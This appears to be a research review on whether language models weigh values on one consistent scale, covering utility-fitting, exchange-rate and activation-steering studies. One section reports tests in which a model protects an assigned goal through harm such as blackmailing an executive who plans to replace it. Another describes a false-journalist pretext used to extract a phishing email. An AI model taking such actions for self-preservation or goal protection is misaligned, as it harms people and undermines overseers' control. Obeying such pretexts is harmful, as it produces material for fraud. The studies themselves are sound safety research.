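Sripada's reply about inconsistent choices is the most important for AI. Suppose half of employers prefer candidate A, who has a good personality, and half prefer B, who works hard. When a third candidate much like A applies, the newcomer takes about half of A's support and hardly any of B's. B now beats A by two to one, so the margin between them rises from 0 to 0.69, even though neither candidate has changed. Sripada explains this with a model in which attention moves at random between personality and hard work, and support for each candidate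 builds up until one reaches a threshold. Only B gains support when attention is on hard work, but A and the newcomer share the gains when it is on personality.

The employers in this model compare every candidate on a single inner scale, but the scale doesn't give stable results when the options change. Sripada therefore defends a common currency in the internal sense by giving up the claim that it must produce consistent choices. If he is right, finding an inner scale in an AI system would not by itself show that the system trades off its values consistently.

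### Keeping or discarding a thought

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes theorizes that the brain has a single final signal, which he calls valence. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he gives the example of someone who thinks of opening a window. If the thought has positive valence, it stays in mind and may lead the person to open the window. If it has negative valence, the brain drops it and searches, partly at random, for another. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things are going well and otherwise turns in a random direction.

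Valence depends both on innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry, and on what a person has learned to expect. Going upstairs for a sweater may be unpleasant, but the thought of doing it can still have positive valence because it includes the thought of being warm. Very different considerations therefore combine into one signal that determines whether the brain keeps or discards a plan, which makes valence a common currency in the internal sense.

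But Byrnes assigns valence to thoughts rather than options. "I will go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" may be appealing, while "I will go to the loud, cold, smelly gym" is not. Going to the gym has no single valence, so the choice can depend on which thought comes up first. Like Sripada's employers, someone could have one inner scale and still make inconsistent choices. In shard theory's terms, a context-bound value could win a conflict by changing how the agent thinks about a plan, as well as by making a stronger bid.

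Byrnes says it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when they find the thought of doing them motivating. The examples of the window and the gym would fit any choice, so they are not evidence for the theory. The substantive claim is that a single signal in the brain determines which thoughts it keeps. Byrnes defends this claim by arguing that the brain learns roughly as actor-critic methods do. Unlike Hayden and Niv's version, his applies the signal at the moment of decision.

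He has also used this picture in a proposal for aligning AI systems that learn as he thinks brains do. The idea is to find the system's concept of human flourishing and give it a strongly positive valence, so that plans involving that concept seem appealing to the system. This depends on the system having a valence signal. Even then, its behaviour would depend on which of its thoughts about a plan involved the concept.

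### From brains to artificial networks

Artificial networks can develop activity that looks like value coding in a monkey's brain. *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition* (2018) describes a network that learned the juice task by reinforcement learning. The network reproduced the monkeys' choices, and its model of the OFC may explain why neurons in the real OFC respond to a mixture of offers, choices and values. But the researchers gave the network the size of each reward as an input and trained it on choices between the two juices, so we can't infer from its activity whether a network would develop a common scale for goods it had never had to compare.

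Brains have an advantage in comparing different goods because hunger, cold and tiredness often conflict, and responding to each takes from the same limited time and energy. Evolution has also had a very long time to adjust the relative strength of innate drives. A common scale in the vmPFC would show that a system with this history can weigh unlike goods together, but it wouldn't show that training on separate tasks has the same result. Palminteri's volunteers were closer to the delivery robot's situation, since they learned about rewards and punishments separately and then had to compare them for the first time. They applied what they had learned in each context and often chose the worse option.

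Artificial networks are much easier to test than brains. Researchers can record every unit, change some of them, and repeat the same choice as often as they like. They can run the test Hayden and Niv proposed, which checks whether a network's response to two small rewards matches its response to one reward of the same total value. They can also control which goods the network compares in training, which they can't do with people, who all grow up having to choose between goods such as food and rest.

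## Do language models trade off values at consistent rates?

Language models can compare almost anything a question can describe, including goods they may never have had to weigh against each other in training. Researchers can ask one model to make thousands of these comparisons and check whether its answers fit a single scale. A common currency in the behavioural sense also requires the exchange rates to stay the same when the wording or setting changes but the stakes don't.

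### From forced choices to a scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per question.

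They then fitted a statistical model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which represents how much the outcome's utility wobbles from one answer to the next. The chance of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. For example, if three outcomes have averages of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the language model should prefer the first to the second 84% of the time, the second to the third 84% of the time, and the first to the third 98% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the model's answers.

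This is looser than additive consistency. Each outcome has its own variance, so a fit can be perfect even when the margins don't add up. For example, if the bottom outcome's variance were 3.5, the numbers inside Φ would be 1 and 0.5 for the neighbouring pairs but 1, not 1.5, for the outer pair.

Across 23 models, the fitted utilities predicted preferences more accurately as the models got larger. Accuracy here means predicting which outcome a model prefers, not how strongly it prefers it. Larger models also gave more decisive answers and had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

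But a very coarse ranking would pass the same test. Suppose a model could only sort the 500 outcomes into five equal groups, from worst to best, and chose at random between outcomes in the same group. Only 3.9% of triples would fall entirely within one group, and a quarter of those would form cycles, which is just under 1% of all triples. Such a model would have no stable exchange rates between outcomes in the same group.

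Other results go beyond a coarse ranking. Larger models gave gambles utilities that were closer to the average utility of their possible outcomes than smaller models did. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

### The price of a life

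To estimate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different amounts of each good, such as different numbers of people saved from terminal illness in each country. They fitted a curve for each good:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

Two amounts are worth the same when their curves give the same utility. If two countries have the same slope, *a*, one life in the first is worth e^(d/a) lives in the second, where *d* is the first country's *b* minus the second's. Small changes in utility can therefore change the rate a lot. With a slope of 1, increasing *d* from 1.1 to 2.3 raises the rate from 3 lives to 10. The researchers left out goods that the curve fitted badly.

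By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives, and one atheist's life at roughly ten Christian lives. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader who had rerun the code objected that the question might be unclear, because a model asked which of two states of the world it would prefer could read them as news about events it didn't control. So the reader spelled out who would die under each choice. For example, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and the other that 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die.

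| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original question | Cost spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the rates moved much closer to one-to-one. If the slopes are equal, the utility gap between atheist and Christian lives shrank by about four fifths relative to the slope.

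The paper's first author replied that he had meant the options as news, which the model should compare with an assumed normal state of the world. The new wording described different states, so he didn't expect identical utilities. If he is right, the two rates don't contradict each other, but the original rate doesn't measure how much the model values a life. The reader illustrated this with malaria. News that someone in the United States has been saved from malaria is partly bad, because it means the person caught a disease that is rare there. The author answered that the actual question didn't have this problem, because people everywhere die of terminal illnesses.

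He also argued that the original question already implied that only one group would be saved. The size of the change makes this doubtful, because stating what the model had already understood should have made little difference.

The author agreed that the models have no single utility function. He reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one-to-one. This is clearer evidence against stable rates than the effect of the new wording, because reasoning first doesn't change how many people live or die.

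Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, and when they relabeled the options, introduced typing errors or added long passages of unrelated programming text. But a correlation across many outcomes depends mostly on large differences in utility, such as the one between a kayak and an asteroid impact. It can stay high while the smaller differences that determine an exchange rate change considerably.

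### Fourteen goals and eighteen harms

Some safety tests give a model a goal that it can protect only by doing harm, such as blackmailing an executive who plans to replace the model. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) used such conflicts to test whether separate judgements combine on one scale. They studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 14 goals and 18 harms ranging from short delays to a hundred deaths.

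They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be more severe, without yet pairing a goal with a harm. They then fitted one scale of importance for the goals and another of severity for the harms, modeling the log-odds of each answer as the difference between the two items' scores. The scales correctly ordered 99% of goal pairs and 98% of harm pairs.

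Next, they paired every goal with every harm, which gave 252 conflicts. In each, the model had to choose between doing the harm and losing the goal. They measured the margin in favour of doing harm from the scores that the network gives to the two possible answers before it picks one. They predicted that margin with a simple formula:

margin = α + β₁ · (importance of the goal) − β₂ · (severity of the harm)

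They estimated α, β₁ and β₂ from some of the conflicts and predicted the rest. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in margins that a prediction explains. An R² of 1 means the prediction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average.

| Prediction based on | R² on held-out conflicts |
|---|---|
| Goal importance alone | 0.234 |
| Harm severity alone | 0.302 |
| Both scales | 0.558 |
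| A free number for each goal and harm | 0.810 |
| Free numbers plus an interaction | 0.888 |

The formula did almost as well on goals or harms that the researchers had left out of the fitting, with R² values of 0.544 and 0.557. So the model's answers about which goals matter more help predict what it would do to protect them.

The formula is additive, so replacing one goal with a more important one should shift the margin by the same amount whatever the harm. If the change adds 2 to the margin when the harm is a lie, it should also add 2 when the harm is blackmail. The fact that 0.234 and 0.302 add up to nearly 0.558 isn't evidence for this. Pairing every goal with every harm makes the two scores uncorrelated, so their contributions would add up in this way even if the true pattern weren't additive.

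Better evidence comes from models that let a goal's effect depend on the harm. Adding this interaction barely improved the fit of the model that used the two scales, but it raised R² from 0.810 to 0.888 when the model fitted a separate number to each goal and each harm. The pattern is therefore mostly additive.

The free numbers, which come from the conflicts themselves, improve the predictions from 0.558 with the original scales to 0.810. They would hardly help if each goal and harm had the same strength in every comparison, so some goals must carry more or less weight against harms than their rank among other goals suggests. This may be partly because judging how severe a harm is differs from deciding whether to commit it.

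The two separate scales also can't determine the exchange rate between goals and harms, just as training can't determine how a robot weighs deliveries against safety if the two never conflict. Jaipersaud and Creager had to get that rate from the conflicts. A strict single scale would also require one point of goal importance to change the margin as much as one point of harm severity, on the original scales. Their formula lets these effects differ, so its success doesn't confirm that they are equal.

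### The same conflict in other forms

A model that trades off values at a stable rate should make the same choice however it has to answer. Jaipersaud and Creager tested this by writing 94 of the conflicts into short fictional stories, then into a simulated mailbox.

The stories made the model much less willing to do harm. The best-fitting line was

margin in a story = −7.53 + 1.10 · (margin in the short question)

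A margin of 5, which means choosing harm 99% of the time, falls to about −2, or 12%. Since the slope is close to 1, the effect is similar to increasing the penalty on every harm by a fixed amount. The differences between goals stay mostly the same, but the rate at which the model gives up goals to avoid harm changes. The ranking of the conflicts also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two versions.

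The form of the answer mattered too:

| How the model met the conflict | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Story, answering with one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Story, describing its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Story, calling one of five software tools | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, with the facts shown but the option left to infer | 25.4% |
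| Mailbox, with the facts left to find | 2.8% |

The clearest evidence against a stable rate is how the model's choices changed when it responded with a tool call instead of a sentence. The story and the stakes were the same, and the model settled the conflict about as often in both versions. But among the cases it settled, the share of harmful choices rose from 52% with a sentence to 85% with a tool call. That share would have fallen if the model had become more careful when its actions seemed more real.

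The 2.8% figure is weaker evidence because in 84% of those runs the model neither did the harm nor refused. In the remaining runs, it did the harm a little over one time in six. A low rate of harmful actions can therefore mean that a model never reached the decision, and such runs provide no evidence about its exchange rates.

In another test, the researchers inserted an answer to the short question and then asked the model to act on it with a tool. The model took the harmful action 98% of the time after a harmful answer and 3% after a refusal. This shows only that, in this simple setting, the model followed an answer it had already been given. It might have chosen differently if the conflict had been presented in another form.

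### Risk, return and the letter A

Financial risk makes exchange rates easier to measure because both goods come in exact amounts. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return, μ, and standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the return varies. They fitted a utility with one exchange rate, β:

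V = μ − β · (σ² + μ²)

A larger β means that the model gives up more return to avoid risk. The estimates ran from about 0.003 for two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3. At 0.003, a model should prefer an investment with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation to one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, because the utilities are 7.0 and 4.6. At 0.011, the utilities are −1.0 and 3.6, so it should prefer the safer investment.

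The formula explained about 89% to 98% of the variation in each of the seven open models. No model preferred an investment that was worse in both respects. Buchanan and Foster also found that when a model preferred A to B and B to C, it usually preferred A to C. Eleven of the twelve models did so at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86% of the time.

The models were much less consistent when the presentation changed. Offered two identical investments, nine of the twelve favoured one letter label over the other by 95 to 5 or more on average. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no harm when the investments are identical. But an exchange rate is the point at which a model is indifferent between two different goods, and a preference for a label can most easily decide the result at that point.

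The researchers also added a third investment that was worse than both of the original two. This should not affect the margin between the originals, but it did in every model. Their index of stability runs from 0 to 1, and it makes Llama 3.1 (8B) look steady and Gemma 4 look unstable. The comparison changes if we allow for how strongly each model responds to utility. Treating the average index as typical, we can convert it into a shift in log-odds and divide by the model's fitted response to one unit of utility, which is roughly one percentage point of return:

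| Model | Stability index | Shift in log-odds | Response per unit of utility | Shift in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 1.6 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.482 | 1.8 |

By this rough measure, the useless option changed Gemma 4's trade-off least. Llama's margins barely changed because they were small to begin with, even for investments that differed a lot. Researchers who compare margins across models need to allow for this, since small margins can make a model look more consistent than one with larger margins.

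Mazeika and colleagues also found that models sometimes chose by position. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders counts such answers as an even split and produces fitted utilities that better predict other choices.

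But the averaging can also hide a preference. Suppose a model's true margin for x over y is 1 in log-odds, so it would choose x 73% of the time if labels had no effect. If it also adds 4 to the log-odds of whichever option is labeled A, it will choose x 99% of the time when x is A and 5% when x is B. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference. Averaging the log-odds instead, as Buchanan and Foster do, recovers the margin of 1.

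A model that couldn't compare two outcomes might also fall back on "A". Thornley's test for gaps in preferences would help distinguish this from indifference. If a model answers "A" in both orders for an egg and a wedding album, researchers can add a dollar to the egg and ask again. An indifferent model should now choose the egg in both orders, while a model with a gap may still answer "A".

### Abstract values and concrete conflicts

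Models also rank broader values differently when the question changes. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a 40-item questionnaire about human values with their answers to concrete dilemmas. In one dilemma, a country could gain power by building a dam that would damage ecosystems downstream. GPT-4o rated on a six-point scale how strongly each response expressed a given value.

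Relative to other values, benevolence and tradition scored higher in the dilemmas than on the questionnaire in all ten models. Power and conformity scored lower in nine of them. Conformity changed the most, falling by an average of 0.99 points.

In another version, the dilemmas demanded an immediate choice and warned that delay would cause systemic failure. Security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 points on average, and pleasure fell in all ten. This may be sensible, since the warning raised the stakes for security, just as a robot with stable exchange rates pays more attention to its battery when the charge runs low.

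The models changed even more when Zhang and colleagues gave them a role. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value's score rose when the model argued for its side of a dilemma and fell when the model argued for the other side. The average difference between the two roles was 2.46 points. But arguing for a side on request doesn't require a change in values, so the result shows mainly that the models can follow a role.

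A model's statements about a value can also differ from its choices. The models continued to defend self-direction when researchers invited criticism of it, but its priority fell in seven of the ten under pressure. Achievement rose in priority in nine, although all ten criticised it when invited to. Asking models to rate their values in a questionnaire may therefore give a poor estimate of their exchange rates.

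Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with choices instead of ratings. They estimated how much models cared about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, first from 15 standard tests of preferences and then from three games about shared resources. Estimates from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played the games, though estimates from one game helped somewhat to predict play in the others.

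In games, choices also depend on planning and on predictions about other players. A model may cooperate because it gives weight to its partner's payoff or because it predicts that the partner will return the favour. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with limits such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat earlier moves, which makes it less likely that they mistook poor planning for selfishness. They also successfully predicted behaviour in one game from another, which suggests that part of a model's trade-off carries over between related settings.

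Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, describe such changes with a priority graph, in which an arrow runs from each value or instruction to those it takes priority over in a given context. The arrows may change with the user, the conversation or the information available, and they may form cycles. A model might put creativity above factual accuracy for a creative writer and reverse the order for a researcher. The graph is a framework rather than an experimental result, and it shows which value takes priority but not by how much.

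Tang and colleagues warn that people can exploit these changes. Someone who wants a phishing email might claim to be a journalist exposing a company that dumps toxic waste, so that the model puts justice above its usual caution. Tang and colleagues propose that models check such claims against reliable sources. This would help against false stories, which could also mislead an agent with stable exchange rates, but not if the model's rates changed with wording that made no factual claim.

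### Three explanations of a good fit

A model's answers may fit a utility function because the model weighs things on a shared scale, because it has absorbed patterns from human writing, or because of how researchers ask the questions and analyse the answers. These explanations are compatible, but they predict different things.

If a model makes choices using a shared scale of value, its exchange rates should carry over to new questions and to actions. Some evidence fits this. Jaipersaud and Creager could predict how conflicts would be resolved when they involved goals left out of the fitting, and Abels and colleagues could partly predict choices in one game from choices in another. But rankings carried over better than exchange rates. When the prompt spelled out what a choice would sacrifice, GPT-4o ranked groups in the same order, but its exchange rates changed several-fold. Qwen2.5 made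 harmful choices 74% of the time when it had to call a tool, up from 48%. At best, these models' exchange rates are stable only when the choice is presented in the same way.

Human writing could explain much of the order in models' preferences. People broadly agree that a hundred deaths are worse than a short delay, so a model that has learned to give the usual answer will rank the two the same way. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of models from different companies become more similar as the models get larger, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the reason.

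They also told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as particular politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between Sanders and Donald Trump was only 0.13. One network can therefore produce very different rankings, depending on whom it is imitating. The ranking it gives as an assistant may likewise belong to the character it is playing.

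A scale learned from text could still guide what a model does. But it would not be evidence that conflicts between trained values create a common currency, because the model could have learned it by imitating people who already rank things consistently. Comparing large models with small ones can't settle this, since they differ in several ways at once. A better test would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of value conflicts, then check whether the copies trained on more conflicts trade off values at more stable rates in conflicts that weren't in their training.

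The method can also create some of the consistency. A forced choice doesn't let a model answer that it can't compare two options. Including many comparisons with obvious winners makes a coarse ranking look precise, and leaving out goods that don't fit the curve makes exchange rates look more regular than they are. These problems don't explain why larger models fit better on the same questions, but they make a good fit weaker evidence for a precise scale.

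The models in these studies differ in age as well as size. Mazeika and colleagues' strongest models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all date from 2024, and Jaipersaud and Creager tested a single model of the same generation. Buchanan and Foster included the more recent Claude 4.6 Sonnet but did not let the models reason first. Zhang and colleagues tested the newest model in any of these studies, GPT-5.6 Sol. It followed its assigned role on all ten values, so greater capability had not made its expressed priorities harder to change.

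## Is there one value scale inside language models?

A common currency in the internal sense must represent value and drive choice, so consistent choices alone can't show that a language model has one. Researchers use probing to look for a representation of value and steering to test whether it drives choice.

### Reading activations and changing them

When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A probe is a formula that predicts something from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

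score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along it the model's current activations lie. If the score rises with how much the model prefers an option, the activations contain information about preference, though the model might never use it.

To test whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while it runs. They can also remove the direction, or copy in activations from another run, as Mini and colleagues did with their maze network.

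A direction inside a model can separate two kinds of prompt well even if removing it barely changes the model's choices. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Google's Gemma-2-9B play a game in which it picked 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In some versions picking 3 also brought pain, and in others picking 2 brought pleasure. A probe separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly, even in the earliest layers. But removing the pain-pleasure direction at a later layer lowered the model's average margin for 2 over 3 only slightly, from 1.25 to 1.125. Very strong steering along the direction moved the margin to 2.19 one way (choosing 2 over 3 about 90% of the time) and −0.31 the other (about 42%). Bianco and Shiller examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so this information may affect choices more in later layers.

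Steering equally hard along a direction that raises the output score for the digit "2" pushed the margin above 51. That direction controls the choice completely, but it represents a digit. A common currency has to represent value as well as control choices.

A value scale doesn't have to use exactly the same weights for probing, which reads value from a model's activations, as for steering, which changes those activations. Suppose one activation equals value plus background noise, and another equals the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. But a change in value alters only the first activation, so steering should change only the first. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested truthfulness and sentiment and found that the best directions for probing and steering differed in this way in 59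 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between the average activations for the two classes, such as true and false statements.

### Predicting a conflict from other conflicts

Che and Wu's Constitutional Value Potentials, whose additive formula section 1 introduced, is the most direct search for a shared scale. Che and Wu wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. One asked for help knocking down a wasp nest that night, which set helpfulness against harmlessness. In the main experiment, an instruction also told the model which value to put first. Another language model then scored how well each response preserved each value, from 0 to 100, and the margin was the difference between the two scores.

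The method has four steps:

1. For each pair of values with scored responses, fit a direction that predicts the margin from the model's activations.
2. Find the single axis that best captures what these directions have in common.
3. Give each value one number, its loading, so that the difference between two loadings matches how far that pair's direction points along the axis.
4. For a pair whose scores were withheld, predict the margin from the two loadings and the response's position on the axis, z.

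In symbols, with λ for a loading:

predicted margin of i over j = (λᵢ − λⱼ) · z

Suppose the first three steps put honesty 0.5 above helpfulness and harmlessness 0.6 above helpfulness. The method then predicts that harmlessness beats honesty by 0.1 · z, without using any responses to conflicts between those two.

Che and Wu measured success with AUROC, the chance that a prediction correctly ranks a randomly chosen response that followed the priority instruction against one that broke it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across five models from three families, the average AUROC for withheld pairs ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. Che and Wu excluded pairs where the instruction alone nearly determined the result, since a prediction could score well on those without using any information about the response.

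These predictions used activations from the whole response, so they may partly reflect what the model had already written. In a separate test, Che and Wu used activations from just before the model began to answer. They still took the axis from other pairs, but this time they fitted its coefficient using scores from the target pair. AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.88, compared with about 0.70 for a classifier given only the text. Before the model writes anything, its activations therefore contain some information about how it will settle a conflict, though this test doesn't check the loadings.

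The researchers also steered Qwen2.5-7B by holding its activations at a high or low position along a direction. The swing is the difference in average margin between the high and low settings:

| Direction | Average swing over eight pairs |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the pair itself | 59.0 |
| Composed from other pairs | 42.8 |
| Random | 3.2 |

The composed directions moved all eight pairs the intended way, although the effect on honesty against wellbeing was small. Steering also made the responses slightly less coherent.

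### Where the predictions fail

The method did worst on conflicts between what Che and Wu call protective values, such as honesty, privacy and fairness. The directions for these pairs had an alignment of at most 0.32 with the shared axis, where 1 would be a perfect match. For nine pairs involving helpfulness or autonomy, the alignment was between 0.33 and 0.65.

Protective values may also be harder to set against each other, because one response can often protect both, as with privacy and fairness. By contrast, a response can't both explain how to knock down a wasp nest and decline to explain it. In the Qwen models, only 46% of responses to the six added protective pairs clearly favoured one value, compared with 81% for the original ten pairs.

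Che and Wu fitted loadings to ten pairs of values, then used them to predict pairs they hadn't collected yet. The loadings correctly placed non-manipulation above wellbeing in two Qwen models, but they put both honesty and fairness in the wrong order with privacy. Privacy and fairness each appeared in only one of the ten pairs. When the researchers resampled the requests for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the loadings put honesty and privacy in the wrong order 88% of the time.

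Nine well-chosen conflicts can link ten values (section 4), but if a value has only one link, an error in that link shifts it relative to all the others. With six more pairs added, honesty and privacy came out in the same order in 97% of resamples for the larger Qwen model, but in only 51% for Mistral, which is no better than chance.

Even the successful predictions are stronger evidence for a ranking of values than for an exchange rate between them. AUROC for a pair stays the same when every prediction is multiplied by the same positive number, so the size of the gap between the two loadings hardly matters as long as its sign is right. In the larger Qwen model, the gap between honesty and privacy was only 0.007, but AUROC was 0.93. The steering test has the same limit, because the composed direction for any pair is either the shared axis or its reverse. Che and Wu say that comparing the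 strengths of different priorities would require further calibration.

### Value in general, or caution?

With a single axis, every predicted margin is a fixed multiple of z. If a change in z raises honesty relative to helpfulness, it also raises harmlessness relative to helpfulness. When a delivery robot's battery is low, it should give charge more weight relative to both parcels and glass, without changing the weights of parcels and glass relative to each other. A single axis can't produce that change, because changing z changes every margin at once.

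It would, however, work well as a dial between doing what the user asks and holding back. Such a dial would predict conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy but be of little use for predicting conflicts between privacy and fairness, which is the pattern Che and Wu found. They suggest that the axis captures a broad contrast with helpfulness or autonomy more than distinctions among protective values.

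Removing the direction that separates refusals from other responses left most of the axis's predictive power intact, so the axis captures more than a tendency to refuse. It could still reflect caution, because a model can be cautious without refusing. For example, a model might agree to write a restaurant review but not pretend to have eaten there.

Adding a second dimension changed AUROC by at most 0.017, which seems to favour a single scale. But four of the five value pairs in that comparison involved helpfulness or autonomy, where a single scale of caution should do well anyway. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many dimensions are needed to model conflicts among protective values.

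The number of axes can also depend on how researchers extract them. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared value directions built for steering with directions built for probing. A single component accounted for 55% to 77% of the variance among the steering directions, while the variance among the probe directions was spread almost evenly over many components. *BACH-V* (2026) likewise found that each value's probe responded mainly to text about that value. A model could recognise privacy and fairness separately and still weigh them on one scale, but finding one dominant steering direction isn't enough to establish that it does.

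### A preference direction under different personas

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models for a number attached to each option. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and let each model choose which to do. They fitted a utility for each task from these choices, much as Mazeika and colleagues did for outcomes. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations as it read each task on its own.

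On new tasks, the probe's predicted utilities correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlation stayed above 0.83 when the new tasks came from a topic the probe wasn't trained on. A probe trained on another network's encoding of the same text did worse, so recognising the kind of task doesn't fully explain the result.

To steer the models, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations on the words of one task and subtracted it from those on the words of the other. Gemma's chance of choosing the first task went from about 1% at one extreme of steering to 99% at the other, even when one task was harmful and the other benign. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The same method had no comparable effect in Qwen, so only Gemma passed both tests.

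Some of their experiments resembled value conflicts. For example, they told the model that it loved maths but hated cheese, then offered it a maths problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's score had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. The direction therefore seems to represent the combined effect of two opposing considerations.

Gilg and colleagues also gave the models personas. One was an "evil" character who enjoys cruelty and dislikes constructive work. The researchers placed harmful and benign responses in Gemma's conversation and compared the probe's average scores for them:

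| Harmful score minus benign score | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on another network's text encoding | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, harmful responses scored higher than benign ones along a direction in Gemma's activations that the researchers had fitted only to the default assistant. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and benign scores shrank but did not reverse.

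The same direction also steered choices under all six personas. When the researchers pushed one task up along this direction and the other down, the average chance of choosing the task they pushed up rose from about 5% to 95%. They could make the evil persona choose a helpful task, which counts against the idea that the direction only increases obedience to the persona's instructions.

### One currency or several?

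A model whose exchange rates change with its persona doesn't have one currency in the behavioural sense. It might still have one in the internal sense, because a persona could change how much the model values each thing without changing the internal scale it uses to compare them.

The evidence for a common currency of value across personas is mixed. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, yet the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24, so the probe's direction must encode something besides the assistant's own preferences. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities.

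When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one non-default persona and applied it to another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the active persona's utilities and a correlation of 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. Probes transferred better when they were trained on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks. This suggests that the preference signal is partly shared across personas and partly specific to each one.

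Whether a model's personas share a representation of preferences may depend on how the model acquires them. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, changing its weights instead of its prompt, and found that probes barely transferred between the default assistant and the sadist in either direction. A probe did transfer to characters that other researchers had trained into a smaller Llama model. Gilg and colleagues suggest that small models may fit several personas' preferences into a shared space, while larger ones keep them more separate.

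One persona's value scale can be a common currency for an agent that always acts in that persona. But an agent that changes persona partway through a job can still waste resources, as the delivery robot did between the harbour and the old town.

A direction's meaning can also change within a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found an "ethics" direction in Gemma 3 that separated ethical from unethical answers. After they told the model it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers, the two kinds of answer swapped places along the direction. The researchers suspect that the direction tracked which answer the model treated as correct in that conversation, which is usually the ethical one. Anyone who read the direction as a fixed measure of ethics would then have mistaken unethical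 answers for ethical ones.

### An axis shared by "good" and "true"

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed certain claims, for example that abortion should be a legal option. The direction along which its activations varied most accounted for 26% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's stance.

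Steering along the axis also changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be, though the researchers hadn't used headlines to find it. They found similar results in all eight models they tested. They compare the axis to the common currency that some neuroscientists look for in the brain.

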